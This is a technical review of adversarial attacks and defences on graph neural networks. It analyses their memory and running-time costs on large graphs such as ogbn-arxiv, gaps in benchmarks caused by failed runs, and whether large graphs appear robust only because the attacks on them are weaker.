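| Graph | Block size | Share of all pairs | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 2,500,000 | 1.3% | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
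| ogbn-arxiv | 10,000,000 | 0.07% | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

The drawback is that the search is incomplete. On ogbn-arxiv, the attack replaces pairs for 400 steps, so it can examine at most 4 billion of the 14.3 billion possible pairs. Geisler and colleagues found that block size hardly matters on small graphs but matters more on large ones, where more steps can partly make up for a small block.

PR-BCD also has to run the model under attack, which can take too much memory on its own. A three-layer GCN on ogbn-products takes about 30 GB just to train, and the attack needs additional memory for gradients. Geisler and colleagues fit the attack on a 32 GB card by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them for the gradient calculation, which saves memory but takes more time.

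For still larger graphs, they attacked PPRGo, a model that computes a single weighted sum over the $k$ most relevant nodes for each node, instead of passing information along edges layer by layer. It finds these nodes using personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to the node visits the others. A targeted attack on PPRGo needs memory proportional to $bk$, however many nodes the graph has. On a citation graph with 111 million papers, the attack used 2.8 GB, while a dense attack would need roughly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes).

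### SGA: a subgraph around the target

SGA saves memory by limiting which edges the attacker can change. It uses a surrogate without nonlinear functions, in which a prediction after two steps depends only on nodes up to two edges away. For deletions, the attack considers the edges in this neighbourhood. For additions, it finds the surrogate's second most likely class for the target, then picks the nodes of that class whose links to the target would raise the loss most, up to a number equal to the budget. The attack then searches only the resulting subgraph.

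The attack may have to check nearly every node in the graph to find these nodes, but it can do this in batches, so it never needs a matrix of all node pairs. However, the restriction can exclude useful changes, such as a link to a node from a third class.

SGA saves little when the neighbourhood covers much of the graph. In ogbn-products, the mean degree is about 50. If neighbourhoods did not overlap, a node would have about 2,550 others two steps away, 129,000 three steps away, and 6.5 million four steps away, which is more than the whole graph contains. Overlaps reduce these numbers, but a single highly connected neighbour can increase them. Geisler and colleagues found that SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB on this graph with three steps and typically more than 32 GB with four.

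### EvA: lists of edge numbers

EvA, the genetic algorithm from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, needs no gradient. It numbers the possible edges from 1 to $n(n-1)/2$ and represents each candidate attack as a list of the edges to flip. In the six-node example, the successful attack deletes 1–3 and adds 3–5 and 3–6, so it becomes the list 2, 11, 12 if we number the possible edges row by row (1–2, 1–3 and so on). The length of the list also keeps the number of flips within the budget.

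In most experiments, EvA keeps 1,024 candidate attacks at once, each stored as a list of edge numbers. With the budget of 21,998 changes calculated earlier for ogbn-arxiv, and 8 bytes per edge number, these lists take 180 MB. Storing one bit for every possible edge in each candidate would take 1.8 TB.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested an older genetic attack on ogbn-arxiv. With a dense representation, the attack ran out of memory at every budget, but it ran after they rewrote it to use lists.

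EvA requires more computation in exchange for this saving, because it runs the model on every candidate. With 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, it needs 512,000 evaluations. To speed this up, the attack can combine many altered copies of the graph into one large graph with separate parts and run the model once on all of them. This takes more memory, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated fewer copies at a time on larger graphs such as PubMed.

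Some methods for attacking large graphs divide the attacked nodes into groups and attack one group at a time, each with its own share of the budget. Each attack starts from the graph the previous one produced. This makes each search smaller, but the combined result may miss changes that only work well together.

### Time is a separate limit

Ngo and colleagues measured how long their attacks take to find one edge change. The table gives seconds per target, excluding the time to train the surrogate model.

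| Attack | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| FGA | 0.005 | 0.28 | OOM |
| SGA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| PR-BCD | 4.4 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| GOttack | 0.15 | 2.9 | 615 |
| Nettack | 0.37 | 8.0 | 1,256 |
| PGD | 3.7 | 158 | OOM |

FGA is the fastest attack on PubMed apart from the naive baseline L1D-RND, but it doesn't fit in memory on ogbn-arxiv. Nettack fits but takes 21 minutes per target. PR-BCD is the slowest attack on Cora because it runs for hundreds of steps even on a tiny graph, so its advantage appears only on large graphs. The PGD figure for PubMed may be too high, since Ngo and colleagues elsewhere report 4,115 seconds for 50 targets, or 82 seconds each.

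At 1,256 seconds per target, Nettack needs about 17 hours to attack 50 targets on ogbn-arxiv, well below the 120-hour limit at which Ngo and colleagues stopped an experiment and marked it "out of resource" (OOR). But they wanted results for one to five changes. If only the search time of 894 seconds grows in proportion to the number of changes, as the PubMed timings suggest, running a separate experiment for each number of changes would take about 211 hours in total. Three repetitions would take over 600 hours for a single victim model.

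Some of this time is avoidable. Nettack adds changes one by one, so a run with five changes also gives the results for one to four. Such a run would take about 67 hours on ogbn-arxiv. Whether Nettack is practical on this graph therefore depends partly on how the experiment is organised.

Theoretical estimates are a poor guide to these times. According to Geisler and colleagues, Nettack's computation, excluding the GNN, grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of changes. ogbn-arxiv has 9 times as many nodes as PubMed, but Nettack takes 157 times as long on it. ogbn-arxiv also has 26 times as many edges and 13 times as many classes, and the implementation may be inefficient.

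On ogbn-arxiv, SGA attacks 50 targets in 26 seconds, while PR-BCD takes 11 minutes, about 25 times as long. Both are practical, so speed alone is not a good reason to choose SGA. PR-BCD can choose partners anywhere in the graph and can attack the victim directly if the victim has usable gradients, whereas SGA depends on its simplified surrogate. PR-BCD also works on much larger graphs when the victim is PPRGo, although each step takes about 15 seconds on the graph with 111 million papers, so the 30 steps that Geisler and colleagues used take about seven minutes per target.

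For a global attack, the number of gradient computations matters more than the number of targets. A greedy attack that recomputes the gradient after each edge change needs 11,578 gradients for a budget of 1% of ogbn-arxiv's edges, while PR-BCD needs 500 steps for any budget that fits in its block.

### What makes a defence expensive

Some defences also create a dense matrix. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation computed from the matrix's leading singular vectors. For ogbn-arxiv, 50 pairs of these vectors take about 68 MB, but multiplying them out gives a dense matrix of 115 GB. A model could avoid building the dense matrix by multiplying the node descriptions by one set of vectors and then by the other. GARNET avoids it by rebuilding the graph as a sparse one.

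Pro-GNN is harder to scale because it trains a value for every pair of nodes, each with its own gradient, and its low-rank penalty requires repeated decompositions of the whole matrix. A full decomposition takes time proportional to $n^3$, so it takes 386 times as long on PubMed as on Cora.

RGDM, the defence from Wang and colleagues, divides the nodes into clusters to reduce the work of predicting edges. For each new node, it first predicts which clusters contain neighbours and then examines only the nodes in those clusters. But during training, its loss as written still compares predictions for every pair of nodes, so the saving applies mainly when it generates nodes.

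Robust aggregation, which replaces the usual weighted sum over neighbours, can take a lot of memory or time even when the graph is sparse. Soft Medoid, a predecessor of Soft Median, compares every neighbour with every other one. With 64 neighbours per node, that is 4,096 comparisons per node, or 694 million on ogbn-arxiv. Soft Median compares each neighbour only with the median, which reduces the total to 11 million. Even so, Geisler and colleagues had to use a smaller version of their Soft Median model on ogbn-products to make it fit, and it lost some accuracy on clean data.

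RUNG repeats its robust estimate several times and updates every edge weight each time, while GCORN has to readjust its weight matrices throughout training. They are by far the slowest defences that Ngo and colleagues timed. The table gives the average training time in seconds for some of the timed defences.

| Defence | Cora | Squirrel | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 1.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| GARNET | 2.6 | 3.5 | 25.8 |
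| GRAND | 6.5 | 28.9 | 93.5 |
| GCORN | 55 | 131 | 4,605 |
| RUNG | 131 | 46 | 4,265 |

The methods' main operations do not explain these times well. RUNG's work should grow with the number of edges, but it trains about 90 times as fast on Squirrel as on PubMed, which has less than a quarter as many edges. GCORN takes 84 times as long to train on PubMed as on Cora, although its weight matrices don't grow with the graph and PubMed has fewer features. Dense matrices in the code could be one reason. Another could be that training stops when validation results no longer improve, so the number of training steps varies. RUNG's time on PubMed has a standard deviation of 2,279 seconds, more than half the average.

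GCORN takes about an hour and a quarter to train on PubMed, and a targeted poisoning experiment retrains the model for every target, so one attack with 50 targets and one budget takes about 64 hours. Tuning adds to this. Ngo and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for RUNG, which would take about 256 hours on a single PubMed split. GRAND trains 46 times as fast as RUNG but has 4,374 combinations, which take about 114 hours, just under the limit. The size of the tuning grid can therefore determine whether a defence finishes, which also affects the ranking of those that do.

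### Which costs to report

Reported memory figures need to be checked against the size of the matrices involved. Ngo and colleagues report that PGD used 415 MB of graphics memory on PubMed, although one dense matrix for this graph takes 1.6 GB. They report almost the same amount for Cora (418 MB), whose matrix is about 50 times smaller. If PGD needed only 415 MB on PubMed, it would need about 31 GB on ogbn-arxiv under quadratic growth, which would have fitted on their 44 GB cards. The reported figures may leave out part of the computation, and they are not good evidence of how memory grows with the graph.

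Papers that report running times should explain what those times include. In their main text, Geisler and colleagues report that training a model on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it for 500 steps takes less than two minutes. Their appendix gives 1.55 seconds per attack step, or about 13 minutes for 500 steps. They attribute such differences to preparation and final processing, which the appendix includes, and call its figures "slightly more pessimistic".

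The same attack can need very different amounts of memory in different implementations. Geisler and colleagues used 4.3 GB for a block of 10 million pairs on ogbn-arxiv, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues could not fit a larger block on an H100, which has many times that much memory.

Papers should therefore report peak memory and running time for each attack and defence on each graph, along with the hardware and whether the code uses dense matrices. They should also report the block size and number of steps for PR-BCD, and the number of candidates and how many the model evaluates at once for EvA. Running times per target are easier to compare than total times, provided the paper lists the time for surrogate training, retraining and tuning separately.

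Papers should report why a run failed and what limit it hit, so that readers can judge whether more memory or time would help. A slightly larger card would not help a run that ran out of memory at 44 GB if its dense matrix takes 115 GB. More time would help a run that was stopped after 120 hours with 30 of 50 targets finished.

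## What happens to a comparison when some models cannot be run?

The comparison covers fewer methods, and those that remain are not a fair sample of the original set. Ngo and colleagues set out to test seven attacks on six graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, the largest, they report results for only three attacks (SGA, PR-BCD and the naive baseline L1D-RND) and two of the four undefended models (the GCN and GraphSAGE), which is 6 of 28 possible combinations. They report no results on this graph for any of their nine defences, so the total including defended models is 6 of 91.

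### Which methods drop out

FGA and PGD ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv because they store a number for every pair of nodes, while Nettack and GOttack were too slow. Three of these four are among the strongest attacks on PubMed, the next-largest graph. With four changes per target after training, they flip these shares of the GCN's targets:

| Attack | PubMed (%) | Results on ogbn-arxiv? |
|---|---|---|
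| Nettack | 58.7 | no |
| FGA | 58.4 | no |
| GOttack | 58.1 | no |
| SGA | 54.3 | yes |
| PR-BCD | 51.5 | yes |
| PGD | 44.8 | no |
| L1D-RND | 18.8 | yes |

On ogbn-arxiv, where four of the seven attacks are missing, SGA ranks first at every budget and against both models. Its lead over PR-BCD is large (36.7% against 23.3% of the GCN's targets with one change), but this doesn't show how it would do against the missing four. On PubMed, SGA ranks fourth among all seven attacks, and it would rank first if the same four were left out. For this reason, ranks on ogbn-arxiv can't be averaged with ranks on the other graphs, which compare all seven.

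Whether a run fails depends on more than the number of nodes. PNA, an undefended model that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, ran on PubMed but exceeded the limits on Chameleon, which has about a ninth as many nodes but far more features per node. If a layer passes every feature along every edge, it handles 113 million values on Chameleon and 22 million on PubMed, based on the sizes listed by Ngo and colleagues. They also let PNA train for up to 10,000 passes over the data, ten times the limit for the GCN.

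### An average that depends on the gaps

RUNG and GCORN have no results on PubMed, where Ngo and colleagues mark them "out of resource" (OOR). The next table compares RUNG with two defences that have complete results on the citation graphs. It gives the percentage of targets misclassified after one change, averaged over the seven attacks, so lower is better.

| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Mean of available results | Mean of Cora and Citeseer |
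|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARNET | 18.91 | 20.01 | 16.03 | 18.32 | 19.46 |
| RUNG | 18.64 | 18.61 | OOR | 18.63 | 18.63 |
| GRAND | 16.26 | 20.47 | 20.40 | 19.04 | 18.37 |

GARNET ranks first and GRAND last when all available results are averaged, but the order reverses when the average includes only the two graphs on which all three models have results. GARNET leads in the first average because of its low rate on PubMed, the one graph on which RUNG has no result.

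Comparing the defences in pairs, on all the graphs where both ran, doesn't produce a ranking either, because RUNG beats GARNET, GARNET beats GRAND, and GRAND beats RUNG.

All these differences are about one point or less, which is too small to support a ranking. The difference is much clearer with five changes per target, where RUNG averages 32.5% on Cora and Citeseer and GRAND averages 41.8%. Even so, Ngo and colleagues rank GRAND as the second-best defence on the citation graphs in their main text but rank RUNG second in the appendix, where RUNG's averages cover two graphs and GRAND's cover three.

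### Can statistics fill the gap?

Missing results do little harm when they are missing for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as a random disk failure. Here the gaps fall on large graphs and computationally demanding methods, and both may be related to robustness. The Friedman test, which is commonly used to compare methods by their average ranks across datasets, needs a complete table. The Skillings–Mack test extends it to incomplete tables but assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the results, which may not hold here.

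One could also estimate the missing value. The simplest model assumes that moving from one graph to another changes every defence's rate by the same amount. Fitted to the table above, it predicts a rate of 17.9% for RUNG on PubMed and an average of 18.4% over the three graphs, just behind GARNET. But the assumption does not hold in the table. Compared with the average on the other two graphs, the rate on PubMed is 3.4 points lower for GARNET, 2.0 points higher for GRAND and 8.3 points higher for GCN-Jaccard.

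It is more honest to calculate which values of the missing result would change the ranking. RUNG would beat GARNET over the three graphs if its rate on PubMed were below 17.7%, and GRAND if it were below 19.9%. If RUNG's rate changed by −3.4 to +8.3 points on PubMed, it would lie between 15.2% and 26.9%. Both thresholds fall within that range, so the order of the three defences is still uncertain.

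Some benchmarks might count a failure to run as the worst possible score. RUNG's average would then be 45.8%, far behind the others. This scoring could suit someone who needs a defence that works on all three graphs within a fixed time, but it doesn't measure how well RUNG resists attacks on PubMed.

The opposite mistake is to record a failure as a perfect score, which is harder to spot. NoisyGNN, a defence that adds random noise during training, has a misclassification rate of 0.00% on PubMed under FGA and PGD at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning. Nettack, however, flips 21.2% of its targets with one change and 60.5% with five.

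The zeros are especially suspicious for poisoning, because Ngo and colleagues retrain the model for every target. Each attack therefore involves 3,750 retrained models over five budgets, and retraining alone would normally change at least a few predictions. They do not explain the zeros, which may come from failed runs. Leaving out the zeros raises NoisyGNN's average on PubMed from 16.05% to 22.5% when the attacker makes one change after training.

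### The model or the protocol?

An OOR entry reflects the model, its code and the experiment together. RUNG's method does not require a dense matrix. Its layers repeatedly solve an estimation problem. An exact solver would have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every node, which has 389 million entries on PubMed. Hou and colleagues replace this matrix with a diagonal one, which takes only 19,717 divisions to invert.

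Tuning probably prevented RUNG from being run on PubMed, since trying all 216 combinations of its settings would take more than twice the 120-hour limit. Tuning with 27 combinations, the number Ngo and colleagues used for GCORN, would have taken 32 hours.

GCORN failed for a different reason. Testing its 27 combinations of settings takes about 35 hours, and training three models with the best settings takes another four. Finding the changes for all seven attacks, five budgets and three repetitions adds about 23 hours. An evasion experiment should therefore take about 62 hours per split, roughly half the time limit, yet GCORN is marked OOR for evasion as well as poisoning.

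The likely reason is the order of the steps. For each target in turn, the published procedure tests the trained model on the altered graph, then retrains it on that graph to get the poisoning result. Retraining GCORN is so slow that the run can hit the time limit before finishing the evasion tests. Running all the evasion tests first would avoid the problem.

Another benchmark, the RGDM experiments described earlier, does include results for GCORN on PubMed. They cover its accuracy under two global attacks, although some of the figures look like copies of others. A global poisoning run takes far less compute than a targeted one because it requires one retrained model instead of 50.

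GCORN's running time also depends on its settings. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025), a thesis that includes the method, analyses how running time changes with the order and number of iterations of the step that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal. Ngo and colleagues don't include these two among the settings they list for GCORN, so a reader can't tell whether a faster version would have finished.

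The missing defences on ogbn-arxiv are even harder to interpret. NoisyGNN trains in two seconds on PubMed and has 36 combinations to try. For tuning alone to exceed 120 hours on ogbn-arxiv, each model would have to take over three hours to train, more than 5,000 times as long. Memory limits, the computation needed for poisoning or a decision not to run the defence could also explain the missing result, but the benchmark's list of tuning runs has the same "NA" for all nine defences, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

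Some results for the slow attacks were also obtainable. At the reported speeds, finding one change for each of 50 targets on ogbn-arxiv, repeated three times, takes about 52 hours with Nettack and 26 with GOttack. Ngo and colleagues report only attacks they could evaluate at all five budgets. Including partial results would have raised the number of attacks in the one-change evasion comparison from three to five.

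### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to average only over graphs that all methods share. The benchmark tests nine defences on five graphs and has results for 41 of the 45 combinations. RUNG and GCORN have no results on PubMed, and GCN-Jaccard has none on Chameleon or Squirrel because of an error in its code. Keeping all nine defences leaves only Cora and Citeseer, or 18 results. Dropping the three incomplete defences keeps all five graphs and 30 results, but it excludes RUNG, one of the more robust defences on the two small citation graphs.

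Separate rankings for small and large graphs avoid this choice. Every method appears in the small-graph ranking, and those that scale also appear in the large-graph ranking. However, there is no overall winner, and the large-graph ranking may be very short.

Equal limits on time and memory make failures easier to interpret if they cover the same work for every method. A limit that includes tuning penalises methods with many settings. Instead, one could test the same number of randomly chosen combinations of settings for every defence. Testing twenty combinations for RUNG would take about 24 hours per split on PubMed, although a shorter search may miss the best combinations.

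Rewriting code to use sparse matrices lets some models run where they would otherwise fail, without changing the method. The rewrite takes work, and the new version may contain errors or behave slightly differently. Running both versions on Cora with the same splits and seeds is a quick check. If their results agree, the sparse version can replace the original on graphs too large for the original to fit in memory.

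### A small graph with a large graph's name

Researchers can also shrink the graph so that every method can run, but this changes the data. Wang, Kharel and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary GNN methods with ones that use large language models, whose cost they describe as substantial. Their paper, *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?*, studies missing or incomplete data rather than attacks. Its "Arxiv" graph has 2,107 nodes, about 1.2% of the 169,343 in ogbn-arxiv. A dense matrix for the smaller graph takes 18 MB instead of 115 GB, so PGD would run easily.

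Robustness on such a sample can differ greatly from robustness on the full graph. Drawing 2,107 papers at random and keeping only the links among them would leave about 179 of the 1.16 million edges and reduce the mean degree from 13.7 to 0.17. Most papers would have no links, leaving little for a GNN to aggregate or an attacker to delete.

A usable sample therefore has to follow the links, for example by starting from a few papers and adding their neighbours. This keeps more edges but favours well-connected papers and a few related topics. The sample can then differ from the full graph in degree, homophily and the mix of classes, each of which affects robustness.

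By the memory estimate in the previous section, a 44 GB card can run PGD on about 29,000 nodes. Even a random sample of ogbn-arxiv that large would have a mean degree of only 2.3, closer to Citeseer's than to the full graph's. Keeping the whole graph for the model and restricting the edges that the attack considers, as SGA and PR-BCD do, usually works better.

If a sample is unavoidable, an attack that needs little compute can test how well the sample represents the full graph. SGA flips 36.7% of the GCN's targets on the full ogbn-arxiv with one change and 58.7% with five. If its rates on the sample are very different, with targets chosen in the same way, results for other attacks on the sample probably don't carry over to the full graph either. A paper that uses a sample should also give it its own name, such as "ogbn-arxiv, 2,107-node sample", and report its mean degree, homophily, number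 of classes and sampling method.

### How to record a failure

A results table should have separate marks for running out of memory, running out of time, crashing and never being tried. A zero should mean only that an attack ran and flipped nothing. Any average or rank should come with the number of graphs and methods it includes. Ngo and colleagues leave OOR entries out of their average ranks and say so in a caption, so readers can see that the ranks for attacks on RUNG and GCORN cover only two of the three citation graphs.

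Counting the failures is also a useful check. The same benchmark reports 12,530 completed runs for one of its tables, based on 12,600 planned runs minus 70 failures. But that table has 140 OOR cells, each representing 15 runs, so 2,100 runs are missing and 10,500 remain.

Each failed run also needs a short note on the stage where it stopped and how far it got, and any finished results should be kept. At the reported training speed, the note for RUNG on PubMed might read: "Tuning stopped at the 120-hour limit after 101 of 216 combinations, at 71 minutes each on one 44 GB card. No attacks were run."

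## Are large graphs more robust, or are the attacks on them weaker?

Much of the apparent robustness of large graphs comes from weaker attacks. On ogbn-arxiv, one change to an attack's search method lowered a GCN's accuracy from 63.5% to 47.6% with the same budget. An attack can be weaker on a large graph because its loss function directs changes to the wrong nodes or because it searches too few of the possible edges. Researchers also sometimes use a simpler attack in place of one that needs a lot of computation.

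### A loss that wastes the budget

A global attack is meant to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Most attacks therefore maximise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, averaged over the attacked nodes. Geisler and colleagues noticed that on large graphs this loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. The attack was using its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

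They propose the tanh-margin loss instead:

$$\ell = \tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\right)$$

Here $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$, and $y$ is the true class. The loss runs from −1 for a node the model confidently classifies correctly to 1 for one it confidently misclassifies. It levels off at both ends, so the attack gains almost nothing by pushing a misclassified node further. It is steepest where the two scores are equal, so the attack gains most from nodes close to the decision boundary.

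Suppose a graph has two classes and three nodes under attack, and one edge change lowers one node's margin, the lead of its true class over the other class, by 1. The table shows how much each possible change adds to three losses. The third, Carlini-Wagner, is also common. It gives no weight to nodes the model already misclassifies and equal weight to all correctly classified nodes, however confident the model is.

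| Node | Margin before and after | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already wrong | −2 → −3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.03 |
| B, barely right | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| C, clearly right | 3 → 2 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An attacker with one change would use it on A under cross-entropy, on C under Carlini-Wagner and on B under tanh-margin. Only the change to B lowers accuracy, from two thirds to one third. Under cross-entropy, the attacker would use a second change on A too, adding 0.97 to the loss.

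A simpler remedy leaves misclassified nodes out of the cross-entropy. This works well for greedy attacks but barely helps PGD. Once a node is misclassified, the masked loss no longer offsets the amount PGD subtracts from every candidate edge to stay within its budget, so the edges that flipped the node lose weight until the prediction is correct again. The tanh-margin loss still has some slope just past the decision boundary, which pushes the node farther from it and makes the node more likely to stay misclassified.

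The next table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora ML after PGD with each loss. It was 82.7% before the attack.

| Budget (share of edges) | Cross-entropy | Tanh-margin | Ratio of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5 | 79.7 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 72.6 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 66.2 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 53.7 | 1.4 |

The choice of attack loss matters most at small budgets, and researchers tend to use smaller percentage budgets on large graphs. An attack on ogbn-arxiv can also waste changes on more nodes that the model already misclassifies. In experiments by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, a GCN misclassified 29% of the test nodes on ogbn-arxiv before any attack, compared with 19% on Cora ML.

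Tanh-margin isn't always the strongest attack loss, though. When Geisler and colleagues transferred attacks from a GCN to a Soft Median model on Cora ML, accuracy at a 25% budget was 71.6% with tanh-margin and 68.4% with cross-entropy. A paper that tested this defence only with tanh-margin would overstate its robustness by about three points. Running both attacks and reporting the lower accuracy avoids this problem.

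EvA, the genetic algorithm, needs no gradient, so it can minimise accuracy directly. On Cora ML with a budget of 10%, a basic version of EvA lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 76.9% when it maximised cross-entropy, and to 48.3% when it minimised accuracy.

### How much of the graph an attack can search

PR-BCD searches one random block of node pairs at a time. The table shows what fraction of all node pairs a block of three million covers in each of three graphs.

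| Graph | Possible pairs | Share in the block | Average candidate partners per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.7 million | 82% | 2,216 of 2,707 |
| PubMed | 194 million | 1.5% | 304 of 19,716 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 14.3 billion | 0.02% | 35 of 169,342 |

Even with fresh pairs at each of 500 steps, the attack would cover only about 10% of those in ogbn-arxiv.

Low coverage weakens an attack less than one might expect from these numbers, because the attacker usually needs only a good partner for each target, not the best one. If 1% of papers are good enough partners for a target, 35 random candidates have a 30% chance of including at least one, and hundreds of fresh blocks will almost certainly include one. A global attack is harder because it must find good partners for thousands of targets in the same run and decide which targets to use the budget on.

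Results from Akhondzadeh and colleagues show how much an attack can miss. On ogbn-arxiv, they ran EvA once on all the attacked nodes together and once on smaller groups of nodes in turn, with the same total budget. The GCN's accuracy was 70.53% before the attack.

| Search | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes together | 66.86 | 66.80 | 65.18 | 63.51 |
| In groups | 61.08 | 56.31 | 51.60 | 47.56 |

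The undivided EvA search had clearly not found the worst case. Doubling its budget from 1% to 2% lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points, although the grouped search did far more damage with 1%. PR-BCD was also a slightly stronger attack than undivided EvA at 1%, lowering accuracy to 66.27%.

Grouping probably helps because a useful change has a more noticeable effect on accuracy when there are fewer nodes and fewer other changes. Without grouping, every candidate attack at a 10% budget contains 21,998 edge changes, and a random alteration replaces about 220 of them at once, so the effects of good and bad replacements largely cancel out in the overall accuracy.

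Grouping also made PR-BCD much stronger on ogbn-arxiv, and it helped more than enlarging the block from 3 million to 10 million pairs. Genetic algorithms are therefore not the only attacks weakened by an undivided search. On Cora ML, however, grouping did not help EvA, presumably because the undivided search already worked well on such a small graph.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since each group gets its own run. A fair control would give the undivided search the same total number of model evaluations. Either way, the 63.51% reflects a limit of the attack and is weak evidence about the graph's robustness.

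The choice of search also changes the comparison between graphs. With a 10% budget, EvA lowers the GCN's accuracy by 39 points on Cora ML. On ogbn-arxiv, it lowers accuracy by 7 points without groups and by 23 with them. Cora ML therefore looks more than five times as fragile as ogbn-arxiv when the ogbn-arxiv attack doesn't use groups, and 1.7 times as fragile when it does. A stronger search might narrow the gap further.

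### SGA and PR-BCD disagree about ogbn-arxiv

Which of two graphs appears more robust can depend on the targeted attack used. The next table gives the percentage of a GCN's targets that each of three attacks flipped in experiments by Ngo and colleagues, with four changes per target made after training.

| Attack | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| PR-BCD | 51.5 | 40.7 |
| L1D-RND | 18.8 | 38.0 |

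The larger graph appears more robust under PR-BCD, but the two graphs appear about equally vulnerable under SGA, and ogbn-arxiv appears twice as vulnerable under the naive baseline L1D-RND.

With five changes on ogbn-arxiv, SGA flips 58.67% of the GCN's targets, PR-BCD flips 39.33%, and the naive baseline, L1D-RND, flips 36.67%. PR-BCD does worse against GraphSAGE, where it flips 28.00% of targets and the baseline flips 34.67%. Its success rate there also falls from 24.67% to 22.00% when the budget rises from two changes to three, which suggests that the attack is not making full use of its budget.

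Geisler and colleagues found the opposite order on the same graph. With a budget of 25% of the target's degree, PR-BCD flipped the GCN's predictions for 92% of targets and SGA for 58%. PR-BCD ran directly on the victim, while SGA had to transfer its changes from a simplified surrogate. When the victim was itself a simplified model of this kind, the gap narrowed, with PR-BCD at 91% and SGA at 83%. Most of SGA's disadvantage against the GCN therefore seems to come from the transfer.

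Ngo and colleagues transferred PR-BCD's changes from a surrogate that was also a GCN, so a mismatch between model types can't explain the attack's poor result against the GCN. Their choice of targets explains only part of it. Even if PR-BCD flipped none of the ten highest-degree targets, it flipped only 49% of the other 40.

An incomplete search is another possible cause. An attacker who changes only a target node's own edges has 169,342 options on ogbn-arxiv, which all fit easily in one PR-BCD block. A block of three million pairs drawn at random from the whole graph would contain only about 35 of them. Rerunning PR-BCD with all of the target's possible edges in the block would show whether the incomplete search was the cause.

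### Simpler attacks on larger graphs

Wang and colleagues used Metattack on their four smaller graphs, but on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit they tested one part of RGDM with "improved DICE", a variant of a much simpler attack. The original DICE deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. It uses no gradients and does not target the nodes whose predictions are easiest to change.

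The averaging model from the discussion of budgets gives a rough estimate of how much less damage an attacker does with untargeted changes. In that model, a node with 14 edges, 65% of them to its own class, flips after six harmful changes. In a graph of such nodes, a budget of 20% of the edges changes about 2.7 edge ends per node. An attacker who concentrates these changes can flip about 46% of the nodes, but if the changes fall at random, only about 6% of nodes receive six or more. ogbn-arxiv has 40 classes and uneven degrees, and improved DICE may choose its edges better, but untargeted changes would waste much of the budget there too.

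The RGDM results are hard to compare across graph sizes because the attacks differ. On the four smaller graphs, under Metattack with a 25% budget, RGDM drops by 3.2 to 4.7 points without the loss that trains it to discard suspicious edges. On ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, under improved DICE with a 20% budget, the part that selects edges adds only 0.87 and 0.99 points. These smaller gains may reflect a weaker attack that leaves less damage to repair, so they don't show that filtering edges matters less on large graphs.

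Substitutions can also affect medium-sized graphs, as with the approximate Metattack on PubMed. A paper that reuses an attacked graph from an earlier study inherits any approximation used to produce it, so the paper should name the graph's source and the exact version of the attack.

### Evidence that large graphs are fragile

When the same attack runs directly on the same type of model, ogbn-arxiv looks far more vulnerable than the small citation graphs. The table shows the percentage of target nodes whose predictions flipped when Geisler and colleagues attacked a trained GCN, with budgets given as a share of each target's degree.

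| Graph | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% | SGA, 25% | SGA, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 38 | 65 | 36 | 51 |
| Citeseer | 42 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 92 | 100 | 58 | 90 |

The two attacks disagree about how fragile ogbn-arxiv is, but both rank it as the most fragile of the three.

Size does not appear to protect even larger graphs. On ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what an MLP achieves without any edges. On the citation graph with 111 million papers, the target model was PPRGo, which sums over each node's most relevant nodes. Attacks with a budget of 25% of a target's degree changed its predictions for about 90% of targets. Adding Soft Median reduced this to about 30%, so defences can be effective even on a graph this large.

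These results show that large graphs can be vulnerable, but not that their size is the cause. ogbn-arxiv also has more classes (40) and lower homophily than Cora, and either difference could make its nodes' predicted labels easier to change.

### What would show a real effect of size

Extra nodes alone cannot protect a target. Suppose a trained GCN classifies a node, and someone adds a thousand new nodes with no links to the rest of the graph. The prediction stays the same, and every attack that worked before still works. The attacker can now also link the target to any of the new nodes, so the worst attack with a fixed number of changes is at least as damaging as before. A larger graph may still be more robust because it has more labelled nodes or more edges per node, but then the protection comes from those differences.

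The same reasoning gives a test for global attacks. One can apply a GCN trained on Cora to 63 separate copies of the graph, which together have 170,604 nodes, about as many as ogbn-arxiv. The clean accuracy is unchanged. An attacker who can change 5% of the edges could repeat the best attack on a single copy 63 times, so the worst-case accuracy is no higher than on one copy. If accuracy under attack is higher on the 63 copies than on one, the whole difference is due to the attack.

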